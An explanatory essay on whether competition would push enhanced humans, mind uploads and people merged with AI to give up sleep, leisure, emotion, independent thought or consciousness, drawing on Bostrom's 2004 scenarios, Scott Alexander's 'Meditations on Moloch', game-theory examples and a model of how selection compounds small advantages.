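# Competitive pressure on enhanced and AI-merged humans to give up unproductive traits

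## What does it mean to shed a trait in order to compete?

People may one day be able to alter their minds far more deeply than education can, by changing the living brain, copying it into a computer, or joining it to artificial intelligence (AI). A small literature, mostly in philosophy, covers how competition would affect people who could do this. Sleep takes up about a third of a life, leisure earns nothing, and fear and grief interrupt work, so a person who could switch them off might outperform everyone who could not. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two ways this could end badly. In one, constant work replaces play, and in the other, efficient minds no longer feel anything. Much of the technology does not exist, but people already face pressure to give up rest for work.

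TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) reports that some OpenAI and Anthropic employees told the BBC that big development pushes can last for weeks and take more than 90 hours of work a week. An engineer who works 90 hours a week and sleeps eight hours a night has 22 hours left, or about three a day, for meals, travel, family and everything else. No treatment can yet safely and permanently end the need for sleep, but if some of her colleagues took one, each would gain 56 hours a week. They could match her output and have far more free time than she does, or they could put the new hours into work and reach 146. If a few did so, and managers began to judge everyone by their output, she would have to decide whether to take the treatment too, even if she likes sleeping.

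Would competition pressure people like her to give up parts of themselves that they value? If so, which parts could they lose and still do the work? Would winning be worthwhile, given what was left of them?

### Enhancement, uploading and merging

An enhancement is a change to a healthy person's body or brain meant to raise ability above its usual level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) similarly reserves the word for biomedical interventions that go beyond restoring or sustaining health. Whether a drug or device counts as an enhancement therefore depends on who uses it and why. For example, surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive advantage. Standard examples include drugs for endurance, memory or mood, and changes to genes or the nervous system. Healthy people already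 use such drugs, but no genetic change yet makes a healthy adult think better. Enhancements bring trade-offs because they target particular capacities and leave the rest of the person unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a longer life with prolonged frailty.

A brain-computer interface is a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, call reading signals "inside out" and sending them "outside in". An inside-out device might turn a paralysed patient's brain activity into speech, while an outside-in device might stimulate the brain to ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Some interfaces need electrodes in or on the brain. Others need only a cap or headband, which is easier to wear but much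 less precise. Implants are still used mainly in medicine, though some of the companies that make them hope to use them for enhancement in the longer term.

An upload, or emulation, is a working copy of a particular human mind that runs on a computer instead of a living brain. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes several ways in which engineers might make one. In the destructive version, they would freeze a brain, analyse it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the record into a model that simulates how neurons behave. In a gradual version, tiny devices would each learn to imitate a single neuron and then replace it, until an emulation had replaced the whole brain. A nondestructive scan would leave the original person alive alongside the copy. Chalmers doubts that the copy would have the same claim as the original to that person's possessions and friends,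 and is unsure whether even a destructive upload would be the same person.

Nobody has uploaded a human being, or even a fly. In 2026 the research institute HHMI Janelia, with computing help from Google, released a wiring map of the male fruit fly's central nervous system. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system of adult male fruit fly*, and enthusiasts soon made it appear to play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and that the one that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained so heavily on one track that it failed on others. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, roughly a hundred thousand times the fly's total. Fewer than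 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025).

Merging with AI means joining a person's thinking to AI so closely that the two act as one agent. The best-known argument for merging is openly about competition. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) attribute to Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, the argument that AI progress threatens to make humans obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. They observe that it is much less clear how humans would do so. No one has merged with AI in this sense.

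People now get a great deal of advice and assistance from AI, and philosophers disagree about how far that falls short of a merger. On the usual view, a calculator is a mere tool because it multiplies for its user without making the user any better at multiplication. Defenders of the "extended mind" reply that a person's thinking already includes the notebooks and phones it relies on. If they are right, the difference between using an AI and merging with one is a matter of degree, and some people may have partly merged with AI without noticing.

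### How a trait disappears

The engineer might take the treatment because she has weighed what sleep gives her against what the extra hours would give her, and she prefers the hours. Her rivals may have influenced her decision, since without them she might never have considered the treatment, but the choice is hers and she could bear the consequences of refusing.

Or her employer might require it. Few employers could demand brain surgery today, and Erler and Müller think coercive pressure to use implants is a worry mainly for armed forces, whose members must obey orders. Devices worn outside the head would be easier to require. Some Chinese schools have tried a headband from the company BrainCo that is supposed to track pupils' attention, and employers in various sectors are interested in monitoring workers' brains to raise productivity. These devices don't remove any trait, but they give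 a school or firm a reading of a person's mind and a reason to want that mind to be different.

A choice can gradually become a requirement. Workers at Meta told the BBC that the company moved staff onto AI teams, which they called being "drafted". "You can't say no – or if you do, you have to quit," said one former employee quoted by TechSpot. A lawyer might consider this consent, but a worker who needs the salary to pay a mortgage might not.

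A trait can also become rarer without anyone giving it up. Through selection, types that gain resources or copy themselves faster come to make up more of the whole. Suppose a town has 100 people who sleep and one who does not, and the sleepless grow to 900 by having children or copying themselves while the sleepers remain at 100. Every sleeper has kept the trait and passed it on, yet sleepers have fallen from 99 per cent of the town to 10 per cent. Bostrom distinguishes this kind of defeat, in which the losers' share of people and wealth shrinks, from a harsher kind in which their resources pass to their rivals until the losers die out.

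Selection can also spread "types" that are not biological, such as firms and ways of organising work. It could spread uploads too, perhaps very quickly, because a copy would need no childhood. Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads could double in days or less. Selection can also act through people's expectations. People who foresee that they will fall behind may abandon their pastimes early, and an outside observer would then see only free choices.

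A census taken a century later might show the same figures in every case, with few people still sleeping. How we should judge those figures, and what we could do about them, depends on how they came about. A law against compulsory treatment would protect the engineer from her employer, but it would do nothing for sleepers who keep all their rights and shrink to a tenth of the population.

### Unproductive by whose measure

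A trait is unproductive only relative to what a particular market or contest rewards, and those rewards change. A fear of heights can keep a roofer from working but rarely affects an accountant's work. Caution that loses a trader money in a rising market can save the firm in a crash.

A low market price also does not settle how much a trait matters. Philosophers distinguish instrumental value, which a thing has "by virtue of its effects on other things" (EA Forum, *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value*), from intrinsic value, which it has for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good for their needs to be met, and that may be good because it pleases them. Eventually the answers reach something that "just is" good, and everything earlier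 in the chain is good because it leads there. People disagree about where the chain stops. The philosopher William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, one of the longest, includes consciousness, friendship, aesthetic experience, freedom, and adventure and novelty. An employer might sometimes pay for some of these, but their place on the list does not depend on it.

The same thing can be valued both for its effects and for its own sake. Someone who values sleep because it makes her alert would lose nothing by replacing it with a pill that worked as well, unless she also enjoys sleeping.

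A further difficulty is that a trait that looks useless may serve a purpose. The peacock's tail seems wasteful, but Bostrom cites the standard explanation that only a fit bird can survive with such a handicap, which makes the tail a reliable sign of fitness to peahens. Gordon and Seth suspect something similar of human speech. People often find out what they think by hearing themselves say it, and in those cases speaking is part of thinking, even if an engineer would see it as a slow channel out of a fast brain and consider a direct link to a computer an obvious improvement.

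A person who edits out a trait as unproductive can make two kinds of mistake. She may remove a trait that was useful in ways she hadn't noticed, which leaves her less capable, and she will soon find out when she falls behind her rivals. Or she may remove one that had no use but was valuable for its own sake. She is then more capable but worse off, and her competitive results won't reveal the loss.

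### What would count as losing each trait

The traits that come up most often are sleep, leisure, emotion, unaided thought and conscious experience. A person can give up each of these partly or entirely, temporarily or permanently. A drug wears off, and an upload might be able to go back to an earlier saved copy. A change that also removed the wish to go back would be permanent in practice.

In the case of sleep, the trait is the need for it. An engineer who works ninety hours a week and sleeps five hours a night is tired because she still needs more sleep. She would have shed the trait only if she could stay awake night after night without harming her health or alertness. If she once needed eight hours and now needed four, she would have shed part of it. Whether losing dreams or the pleasure of dozing off also counts depends on what she valued about sleep.

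Leisure is time spent on things for their own sake, and Bostrom's examples include games, dancing, sport, conversation and philosophy. A worker may lose all free evenings and still long for them. If the desire goes too, the loss is more complete and harder to detect, because the worker no longer complains. In an intermediate case, a company schedules games because rested staff produce more. People still play, and may still enjoy it, but the company keeps the games only to maintain output and would have no reason to continue them if something cheaper had the same effect.

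Emotion covers feelings such as fear, love and grief, and their influence on what a person does. A person has lost an emotion when they no longer feel it in circumstances that would once have caused it. A frightened surgeon who keeps a steady hand has controlled her fear but still feels it. Gordon and Seth imagine interfaces that would adjust people's moods to help them function in demanding situations, and Erler and Müller mention military interest in regulating soldiers' fear. A device that reduced a soldier's fear for an hour of combat and then let it return would take away much less than one that left the soldier unable to feel fear at all. A person might also lose one emotion and keep the others.

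Unaided thought is the capacity to remember, reason, write and decide without help from a system outside one's own mind. Outsourcing is handing one of these tasks to such a system. A driver who uses a navigation app out of laziness is outsourcing, but she has lost the ability to navigate only if she could not get home with a map when the battery died. Decisions are more complicated. Some philosophers have proposed a moral adviser, an AI that would work out what a person's stated values imply and recommend what to do. Someone who always followed its advice would be acting on her own values but might lose the ability to reason from them. On the extended mind view, an adviser that is always present could be part of the person who consults it, so relying on it might not count as outsourcing.

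Philosophers usually mean experience when they talk about consciousness. In Chalmers's phrase, there is something it is like for a person to see, hear, feel and think. A person who lost experience might go on talking and working as before, but would no longer feel any emotion or pleasure. Behaviour is not a sure guide to whether this has happened, and there is no "consciousness meter" to test for it. The issue is most pressing for uploads. Those who hold that consciousness is essentially biological conclude that an upload would have none. Functionalists, who hold that the right causal organisation is enough, conclude that a good enough copy would be conscious, and Chalmers leans towards this view. An engineer who gave up sleep could miss it and regret the choice, but an upload without experience could not feel any loss, even if it reported every day that it was perfectly content.

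## Why might competition favour people who give up play, feeling and independent thought?

In 2004, Bostrom described two futures, one of which was a world run by capable minds that feel nothing. He was arguing against the view that further evolution will probably keep improving things, which he called Panglossian after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. The argument for this view is that evolution has led from mindless cells to creatures with language and reason, and culture has since made their lives longer and richer.

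Bostrom has two objections. The first is that life's record of success may owe a lot to luck, since we would see such a record however rare success was. Even if life had died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, any observers would be living on one of the others. His second and main objection is that even a trend that was almost inevitable until now could change direction. He leaves aside sudden catastrophes and any decline into simpler forms of life. In both of his scenarios, society keeps growing more complex and capable but loses what made it worth having.

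### Buying in a mind piece by piece

The outsourcing scenario begins when some people upload their minds and make many copies of themselves. Neuroscience and AI advance until engineers can isolate the parts of a mind that do particular jobs, which Bostrom calls modules, and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and so earn more, which pushes everyone to adopt it.

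Each upload can then decide, ability by ability, whether to keep its own or buy a better one. It might give up knowing arithmetic and have "Arithmetic-Modules Inc." do its accounts. It might next hire a language module to put its thoughts into words. Finally, it might hand over decisions about its own life to an executive module, which would scan its goals and manage its assets to fulfil them. Each purchase is much like hiring an accountant. Bostrom compares uploads that would prefer to do these things themselves to people who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. These uploads would be less efficient and would lose out over time.

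The trade in modules might never get that far, because a mathematics module may work well only with a language module made to fit it, and both may need a matching executive module. If so, bundles about the size of a human mind would remain the most efficient. Bostrom raises this objection himself and replies that human-like minds may be the best design only for brains, which cannot copy their parts or open a fast link to part of another brain. Without those constraints, there might be "no niche" for human-like minds. This reply shows that the scenario is possible, but not that it is likely. Economists have studied a similar question since Ronald Coase asked why firms exist. Firms buy some services and keep others in-house, because finding, instructing and checking a supplier costs money. Uploads would have such costs too, so they might stop well short of outsourcing everything.

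If they did not stop, Bostrom asks, would we care about the resulting systems for their own sake? Most people value corporations and states only as far as they serve human beings, because they assume that a corporation feels nothing beyond what its members feel. Nor does anyone think a neurosurgeon harms a patient's epileptic brain tissue by removing it. A future society might contain many systems larger or smaller than a mind, and some very intelligent ones of about the same size, yet contain nobody whose welfare matters. It would be very wealthy, but nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom calls this "an uninhabited society". He thinks a conscious mind on silicon would matter as much as one made of neurons, so he does not object to machines as such.

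The weakest step is the one from outsourcing to the loss of consciousness. An upload that outsources arithmetic is presumably as conscious as before, and Bostrom does not say which later outsourced function would end its experience, or why. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats the question as open. Consciousness might come with any mind that can model itself and the world and has some capacity for introspection. If so, a lot of consciousness would survive even very fierce competition. An executive module that ran an upload's life would need a detailed model of the upload and its situation, so experience might move into the module instead of disappearing. If consciousness is more easily lost than that, a society with no conscious members remains possible.

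### All work

In Bostrom's other scenario, minds stay conscious but stop doing anything for its own sake. People enjoy jokes, dancing and friendship because a taste for such things, or for something like them, helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce, but he sees no guarantee that it will keep helping. The best way to get ahead might be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", such as repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure. An engineer who no longer needed sleep but still wanted her evenings free would get less done than a rival who didn't want them.

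These workers might be content. Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Superintelligence 18*, Katja Grace's summary for an online reading group, lists some reasons they might be. Selection would probably favour uploads that like work, happiness might make them work harder, and they would escape some present causes of unhappiness, such as injury. The 2004 paper still counts their world as a disaster, because it lacks most of what gives life value. Someone who thinks that only how a life feels matters would disagree, and could consider such a world a success if its workers were happy.

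### Why past survival is weak evidence

Bostrom argues that play and consciousness could still be lost, even though they have survived a very long period of competition, because human nature is in "evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning that people's inclinations do not fit the conditions they now live in. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate as much sperm as he could to sperm banks, and a woman would donate eggs, but hardly anyone does this. Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support, even though the welfare system would keep any extra children alive. Evolution gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which used to be enough to produce descendants, but contraception has weakened the link between these desires and having children.

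If technology and society stood still, Bostrom would expect selection to close this gap. People might evolve a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive dislike of birth control. Cultural change could close the gap sooner. He cites the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, whose women averaged nine children, according to a 1953 study. A trait that is common today may therefore be one that selection has not had time to remove.

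Prosperity lets unproductive traits last longer. Thomas Malthus warned that population growth would keep people poor, but over the past two centuries the world economy has grown faster than the population, so average incomes have risen. Bostrom thinks the poverty Malthus predicted has only been postponed, because people want few children and biology limits how fast they can have them. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes some fifteen years to mature. Uploads could copy themselves almost at once. Without limits on copying, their numbers would grow faster than any economy, and their incomes would fall towards subsistence. An upload that earns barely enough to pay for the computer it runs on cannot spend an evening singing in a choir, as a person who earns several times what she needs can.

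This is a good reason not to rely on the past, but it does not show that play or feeling has stopped being useful. Bostrom also grants that disequilibrium cannot explain everything that looks useless. Long before contraception or welfare, people in the Pleistocene did many things with no obvious practical use, as do other animals. Some of this behaviour probably had a function.

### Could art survive as a signal?

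One possible function is to advertise, as the peacock's tail does, qualities that others cannot easily see, such as health, intelligence, status or the strength of one's allies. If future minds need to prove their quality to one another, they might keep writing songs. Bostrom cannot rule this out, but he gives three reasons to doubt it.

Many of nature's showiest displays evolved to attract mates. Uploads would reproduce by copying, so they wouldn't need to attract mates to reproduce, though they might still have employers and allies to impress.

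People may also find less wasteful ways to prove their worth. A bank deciding on a loan looks at statements and ownership certificates and pays less attention to the applicant's Rolex. Bostrom imagines auditing firms that could inspect a client directly and certify what they found. Lying would still take a lot of effort, but proving the truth would take far fewer resources than growing a peacock's tail. One member of the reading group asked why men don't already court women with an accountant's certificate of their wealth, fitness and social skills. The replies in *Superintelligence 17* were that the first man to try it would look strange, which is a bad signal in itself, and that a taste for art shows culture as well as money. These are fair points about courtship, but an employer who hires an upload is in a position more like the bank's, and an auditor could test for good taste if the job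 required it.

Lastly, a costly display may have no value apart from what it signals. Kwakiutl chiefs on the north-west coast of America competed by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth, and some young men show their toughness through gang violence. Future minds might signal constantly and still produce nothing we would call art. This is the most secure of the three replies because it does not depend on any guess about technology.

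Bostrom extends the hope about signals to consciousness itself, but he does not mention a further difficulty. A signal works only if others can detect it, and there is no test for experience. If an upload could imitate feeling using fewer resources than actual feeling requires, the imitation would impress others just as much.

### Dying out and dwindling

Bostrom calls agents that stay conscious and keep up activities valued for their own sake "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for a flourishing life. They compete with fitness-maximizers, which spend everything on growing, copying themselves or gaining resources. Eudaemonic agents could lose this competition, either dying out or becoming an ever smaller share of the population.

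He doubts that the milder outcome could last, since the fitness-maximizers might eventually seize what the others still had. But he thinks it would be a disaster even if it lasted. Strict property rights would protect only what eudaemonic agents already held, and their more efficient rivals would reach most of the unclaimed space and matter first.

If a thousand musicians kept their island forever while tireless workers settled every other island, the musicians would still have their homes and concerts. The loss Bostrom regrets is the music that other people might have made on the other islands. How bad this is depends on whether it is a loss when good lives that could have existed never do, which is disputed in ethics. Someone who thinks it isn't a loss would be sorry if the musicians died out but fairly calm if they only became a tiny minority.

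Bostrom mentions another outcome only in parentheses, but it is closer to the engineer's situation. Some eudaemonic agents might survive by losing their eudaemonic inclinations, or by permanently suppressing them to stay competitive. Nobody would have died, and the musicians' descendants would still own the island, but they would no longer make music.

Even in open conflict, more efficient agents would not necessarily defeat eudaemonic ones. Bostrom points out that alliances could include both types. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side early and be safe from then on.

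### What the argument takes for granted

For competition to remove a trait in the way Bostrom describes, four things have to be true:

1. Some people give up the trait while others keep it.
2. Those who give it up can pass the change on, to children, copies or imitators.
3. Giving it up makes them better at gaining resources, after all the costs.
4. Nobody enforces a limit that stops them from profiting.

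Bostrom argues for the first at some length. New kinds of mind could arise when uploads combined modules, added abilities, learned things or took up new ideas, even if they prevented random copying errors by checking each copy before running it. He also thinks it safe to assume that some people alive today would copy themselves many times and happily give up leisure if it helped them to multiply. This is plausible, although someone who works 90 hours a week during a big push at an AI company may not want to work that way permanently.

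The second follows easily if uploading becomes possible, because an exact copy wants whatever the original wanted. The case is much weaker for people with ordinary bodies, whose children would not inherit the effects of a drug treatment and might not share their parents' ambition.

The third is almost entirely an assumption. Bostrom says that drudgery will "perhaps" be what maximises fitness, and when discussing policy he explicitly assumes that outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many tasks. The answer could easily differ from trait to trait. A calculator already beats mental arithmetic, but that is no evidence that a mind without fear, or one that never played, would do better work.

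Both scenarios describe what Bostrom calls "freewheeling" evolution, which nobody controls, and he thinks people could change this. But he argues that a free market would not protect eudaemonic agents by itself, and that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top and no outside rival, could enforce limits on this evolution.

Because so much is left to assumption, his conclusion is cautious. He writes that the paper "will not claim that this is what will happen", and he sees no strong reason either to accept or to reject the idea that evolution is heading this way by default. He claims only that we cannot rule it out and should stop being confident that things will turn out well. The paper is therefore not evidence that play will disappear, and showing that play might still be an advantage in the future would not refute its claim.

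### *Meditations on Moloch*

The worry reached a wider public through *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is the ancient god of child sacrifice, and Allen Ginsberg used the name in a poem about modern civilisation. Alexander uses the name for whatever keeps people doing things they all hate.

He calls the underlying pattern a multipolar trap. People competing for one thing can do better by sacrificing something else they value. Those who do so get ahead, and the rest have to follow or drop out. In the end everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is further ahead. In one of his examples, parents compete for houses near good schools. Some families take a second job to afford one, prices rise, and the other families have to do the same. They all end up with the houses they would have had anyway, but less time at home.

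Alexander takes most of his cases from the present, whereas Bostrom's depend on future technology. Alexander asks why competition hasn't already destroyed everything people value, and finds four things that hold it back. The first is temporary plenty. He compares our age to the feast after a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, before enough animals arrive to finish it. The second is the body's limits, because a slave owner who never let his slaves sleep would get less work out of them. Third, competition often rewards those who serve people well, as when a coffee grower has to please drinkers and attract pickers. Fourth, people can coordinate through laws, customs and institutions.

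He fears that technology will weaken these restraints. A grower with robots to pick coffee no longer has to attract pickers, and a slave owner with a drug that keeps people awake no longer has a reason to let them rest. The engineer's need for sleep limits her output, but it also prevents her employer from demanding 146 hours a week, because she would collapse. In a later essay, *Ascended Economy?*, he imagines companies run by algorithms that trade only with one another, in an economy that grows forever without benefiting anyone.

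How far a trait spreads depends heavily on whether children keep it, as one of Alexander's examples shows. Quiverfull is a Christian movement whose members try to have as many children as possible. Its supporters calculate that if they began as 2 per cent of the population and had eight children per family while everyone else had two, they would be half the population within three generations. But by their own account about 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate a couple with eight children would raise fewer than two who stayed, too few to replace the parents.

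Critics have found the essay too gloomy. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that it seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish, and suggests that niceness could win if they were only 95 per cent selfish. A little generosity would help where people can see the trap and choose, as the house-hunting parents might. It would help less against selection. Alexander imagines rats on a crowded island, where one sect gives up art to spend more time finding food. However generous they were, the rats that kept making art would leave fewer descendants.

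Carlsmith instead complains that the essay does not properly separate two problems. One is an arms race, in which both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so an agreement they could trust would leave both better off. The other is an agent that wants growth for its own sake and so has no reason to sign such an agreement. If all the engineer's colleagues enjoy sleep and would take the treatment only for fear of falling behind, a pact to refuse it would suit everyone. But if one of them cares only about work, she gains nothing from the pact and will take the treatment whatever the others decide. Bostrom's fitness-maximizers are like her, so an agreement among everyone else would also need a way to restrain them.

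## How large must an advantage be before it matters?

If people decide by comparing their own options, even a tiny advantage can make everyone give up a trait. Under selection, a small advantage can take a thousand years to matter, while a large one can take less than ten. Two simple models show why, though both leave out a lot about real people.

### Two engineers and a treatment

Suppose the engineer and a colleague want the same promotion, and each can take a treatment that ends the need for sleep. The table shows how good each outcome would be for each of them, counting sleep as well as pay. The engineer's score comes first.

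| | He keeps sleeping | He takes the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **She keeps sleeping** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **She takes the treatment** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If he keeps sleeping, she scores 3 if she does too and 4 if she takes the treatment. If he takes it, she scores 1 by refusing and 2 by taking it. Either way she gains a point by giving up sleep, and so does he. So they both take the treatment and score 2 each, though each would have scored 3 if neither had taken it. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026), a review, describes the worse result for both as the game's only equilibrium, the one outcome where neither player can do better by changing course alone.

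One way to get these scores is to add 2 points for being ahead, subtract 2 for being behind, and subtract 1 for losing sleep. When both engineers take the treatment, neither is ahead, and each loses a point for the lost sleep. Being ahead is a positional advantage, a gain that comes only from outdoing others and vanishes when everyone makes the same change. The advantage doesn't have to be large to make the treatment worth taking. If being ahead added only 1.1 points and being behind subtracted 1.1, each engineer would still gain a tenth of a point by taking the treatment, whatever the other did, but if both took it, each would end up a full point worse off than if neither had.

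Such a small temptation is also easy to outweigh. Suppose the engineers' friends would think less of anyone who took the treatment alone, and their disapproval lowered the score for doing so from 4 to 2 in the original table. If both engineers slept, neither would then have a reason to change. But if she expected him to take the treatment, she would still take it too. The game now has two stable outcomes, and the one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together.

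In *Enhancement and Equality*, Bognar (2012) gives the example of a prenatal therapy that makes children grow taller. Tall people earn more on average, so the first parents to use it give their children an advantage. Once all parents use it, that advantage disappears, but no family can safely stop, because a child who went without would now be shorter than the others. Paying for the therapy also hurts a poor family more than a rich one, because the poor family has more urgent uses for the money.

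Competition for places on doctoral programmes could work in a similar way. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models professors who want their research assistants to win these places and can use AI to strengthen their records. In the model, admission depends on rank, so every professor does best to escalate, and when they all do, the standard for a good record rises. This result follows from the model's assumptions about admissions, and real admissions may depend less strictly on rank.

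### When everyone gains

Many enhancements would do more than move people up a ranking. A better memory, for example, is useful even if everyone else has one too. Suppose the sleepless engineers also produce more, and each gains 2 points from this extra output whatever the other does. An engineer who takes the treatment alone now scores 6, while the one who refuses still scores 1. If both take it, they score 4 each, which is better than the 3 they started with, so they no longer face a dilemma.

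The dilemma goes away only if the absolute gain from extra output is larger than the loss from giving up the trait. If the extra output were worth only half a point to each of them, both would end on 2.5, and they would wish that neither had taken the treatment even though they produced more than before.

People differ in how much they lose by giving up sleep. In the earlier case where extra output is worth 2 points, suppose the engineer loves sleep so much that losing it takes 3 points from her score instead of 1. Once her colleague has taken the treatment, she scores 2 by taking it and 1 by refusing. She therefore takes it and ends up a point worse off than when they both slept, while he ends up a point better off. The firm's accounts would show that both now produce more, but not that she is worse off.

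The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that many enhancements would become more valuable as more people had them, because many very intelligent people could do things together that a few could not. Bognar accepts this but replies that positional losses might still be larger than these gains, and that nobody can tell before knowing what the technology is like.

He also shows that when enhancement is harmful enough, some people enhance and others refrain. In his second model, someone who enhances alone scores 1 and the other person scores 0, while two people who both refrain score a half each. If both enhance, each scores (1 − c)/2, where c is the harm that widespread enhancement does to society. When c is between 0 and 1, everyone enhances and everyone is worse off than if all had refrained, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When c is 2, two enhanced people score minus a half each, so anyone facing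 an enhanced rival does better to refrain and score 0. In a large population, a fraction 1/c enhance, which is half when c is 2 and a quarter when c is 4. Bognar expects that mostly people who were already well off will enhance. Many of the others would keep the trait but fall behind.

Even people who want an enhancement for its absolute benefits, such as a better memory, can end up worse off relative to others. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, imagines enhancements that improve as fast as consumer electronics, including some, such as changes to embryos, that can't be updated later. People would be at their peak relative to others for two or three years in their early twenties, instead of 20 or 30 years, and would then spend the rest of their lives behind younger rivals. Sparrow thinks people might accept this decline if enhancements took decades to improve. He also allows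 that people could perhaps swap one sleep-reducing drug for a better one, so his argument applies less to such drugs than to changes made before birth.

### How a small difference compounds

How fast selection makes a trait rare depends on growth rates. Suppose people who keep the trait start with a share s of the population, and their rivals' growth rate is higher by d a year. There are (1 − s)/s rivals for each keeper at the start, and this ratio grows by a factor of e^(dt) over t years, where e is about 2.718. The keepers' share after t years is therefore:

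**1 / (1 + ((1 − s)/s) × e^(dt))**

Growth common to both groups does not change their shares of the total. If those who keep the unproductive traits start with 99 per cent, they fall to half once the ratio of their rivals' size to their own has risen 99-fold.

| Difference in growth rate, d | Years until keepers fall to 50 per cent | Years until they fall to 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 919 | 1,838 |
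| 0.05 | 92 | 184 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 18 |

When d is 0.005, the rivals gain about half a per cent on the keepers each year, and most people would never notice. When d is 0.5, they gain about 65 per cent a year. The early years can still look harmless, because the keepers have 89 per cent after five years, but after fifteen they have only about 5 per cent. The rivals' initial share makes surprisingly little difference. If only one person in a million had given up the trait at first, the keepers would fall to half in about 28 years instead of nine.

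Selection can spread a way of life that makes people worse off. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the example of farming, which fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did. Farmers therefore tended to win when the two groups fought over territory, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. The change took thousands of years, and Assadi thinks most people would not have chosen it if they could.

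### What makes the difference large, or zero

A more productive group does not necessarily grow faster. If an engineer works 146 hours a week instead of 90, she might produce 62 per cent more. If 1 per cent of the workforce did the same and spent the extra pay on bigger flats, they would earn about 1.6 per cent of all wages, and that share would not grow. The advantage compounds only if they use it to grow, for example by investing the money, paying for copies of themselves or persuading other people to join them.

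Copying could make d very large. A group that starts at 1 per cent needs fewer than seven doublings, relative to everyone else, to reach half. That would take about 166 years if each doubling took a human generation of 25 years, but less than seven weeks if uploads doubled every week. Speed would also raise d. If faster computers let uploads do everything involved in earning and copying ten times as fast, d would rise tenfold. Assadi adds that digital minds might be easy to modify for particular jobs, so selection would also have more variety to act on.

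*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) notes that exponential reproduction cannot continue forever because each entity takes up space. But a limit on total numbers does not by itself protect the people who keep a trait. In a city with room for a million uploads, where owners rent each vacant computer to the highest bidder, the population could stay at a million while efficient uploads gradually replaced all the others. The limit would bring d to zero only if existing residents could keep their places.

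Diminishing returns can protect keepers even without a limit. Suppose the advantage, d, starts at 0.05 but halves every ten years, because each further gain in efficiency is worth less than the one before. Keepers who began at 99 per cent would never fall much below 98 per cent. If the advantage stayed at 0.05, they would fall to 50 per cent in 92 years. Anyone who predicts that a trait will disappear therefore has to show that the advantage of losing it will last.

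Technological change makes this harder to show. Assadi argues that in recent history one level of technology has replaced another so quickly that selection has had little time to favour the institutions best suited to each. An advantage of 0.005 would have to last nine centuries to reduce the keepers from 99 per cent to half, and few kinds of work have stayed the same for that long. He warns that selection could catch up if technological progress slowed.

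### Rivals who would stop and rivals who would not

Like an arms race, the engineers' original game is negative-sum in Carlsmith's sense, because it leaves every side worse off than some available alternative. His standard example comes from *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998), which applies selection to colonists spreading through space. In Carlsmith's version, each side wastes huge resources to reach new territory first, though they would all prefer to go more slowly. Better ways to make and check promises would help, and he is fairly optimistic that technology will provide them.

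The colleague has less reason to agree to a pact if he doesn't care about sleep. In the original game, he would score 3 whether both took the treatment or neither did. If he also valued extra output for its own sake, he would prefer that they both took it. The engineer could still offer him something in return for agreeing, such as money.

His indifference to sleep doesn't necessarily give him an advantage in everything. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers the claim that for any strategy an AI with the wrong goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an equivalent one. Carlsmith uses a more general version, in which agents with good values can copy any rival's winning strategy and so have no built-in disadvantage. If a rival gets rich by buying land, a person who wants the money for concerts can buy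 land too, and the two will behave alike until it is time to spend the money.

This works less well when the winning strategy is to give up a trait. The engineer can't copy a colleague who never sleeps and also keep sleeping. She could invest in a company that employs sleepless workers, and her wealth might then grow as fast as theirs. Carlsmith similarly separates the people or machines that do the work from the values that direct it, as when parents hire a guard to protect their children. But investing requires savings, which someone who lives on her wages may not have.

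She also has to understand the strategy. Replying to Christiano, the commenter Wei Dai objected that people may be unable to copy a plan that is too complex or subtle for them to understand. An unenhanced investor might be unable to copy an enhanced one for this reason. Christiano offered the assumption as something to use in an argument, and agreed that people might waste their resources on plans that only seemed good at the time. Carlsmith lists other ways the assumption could fail. Some agents might lie when others would refuse to, or save effort by not checking whether their values were changing.

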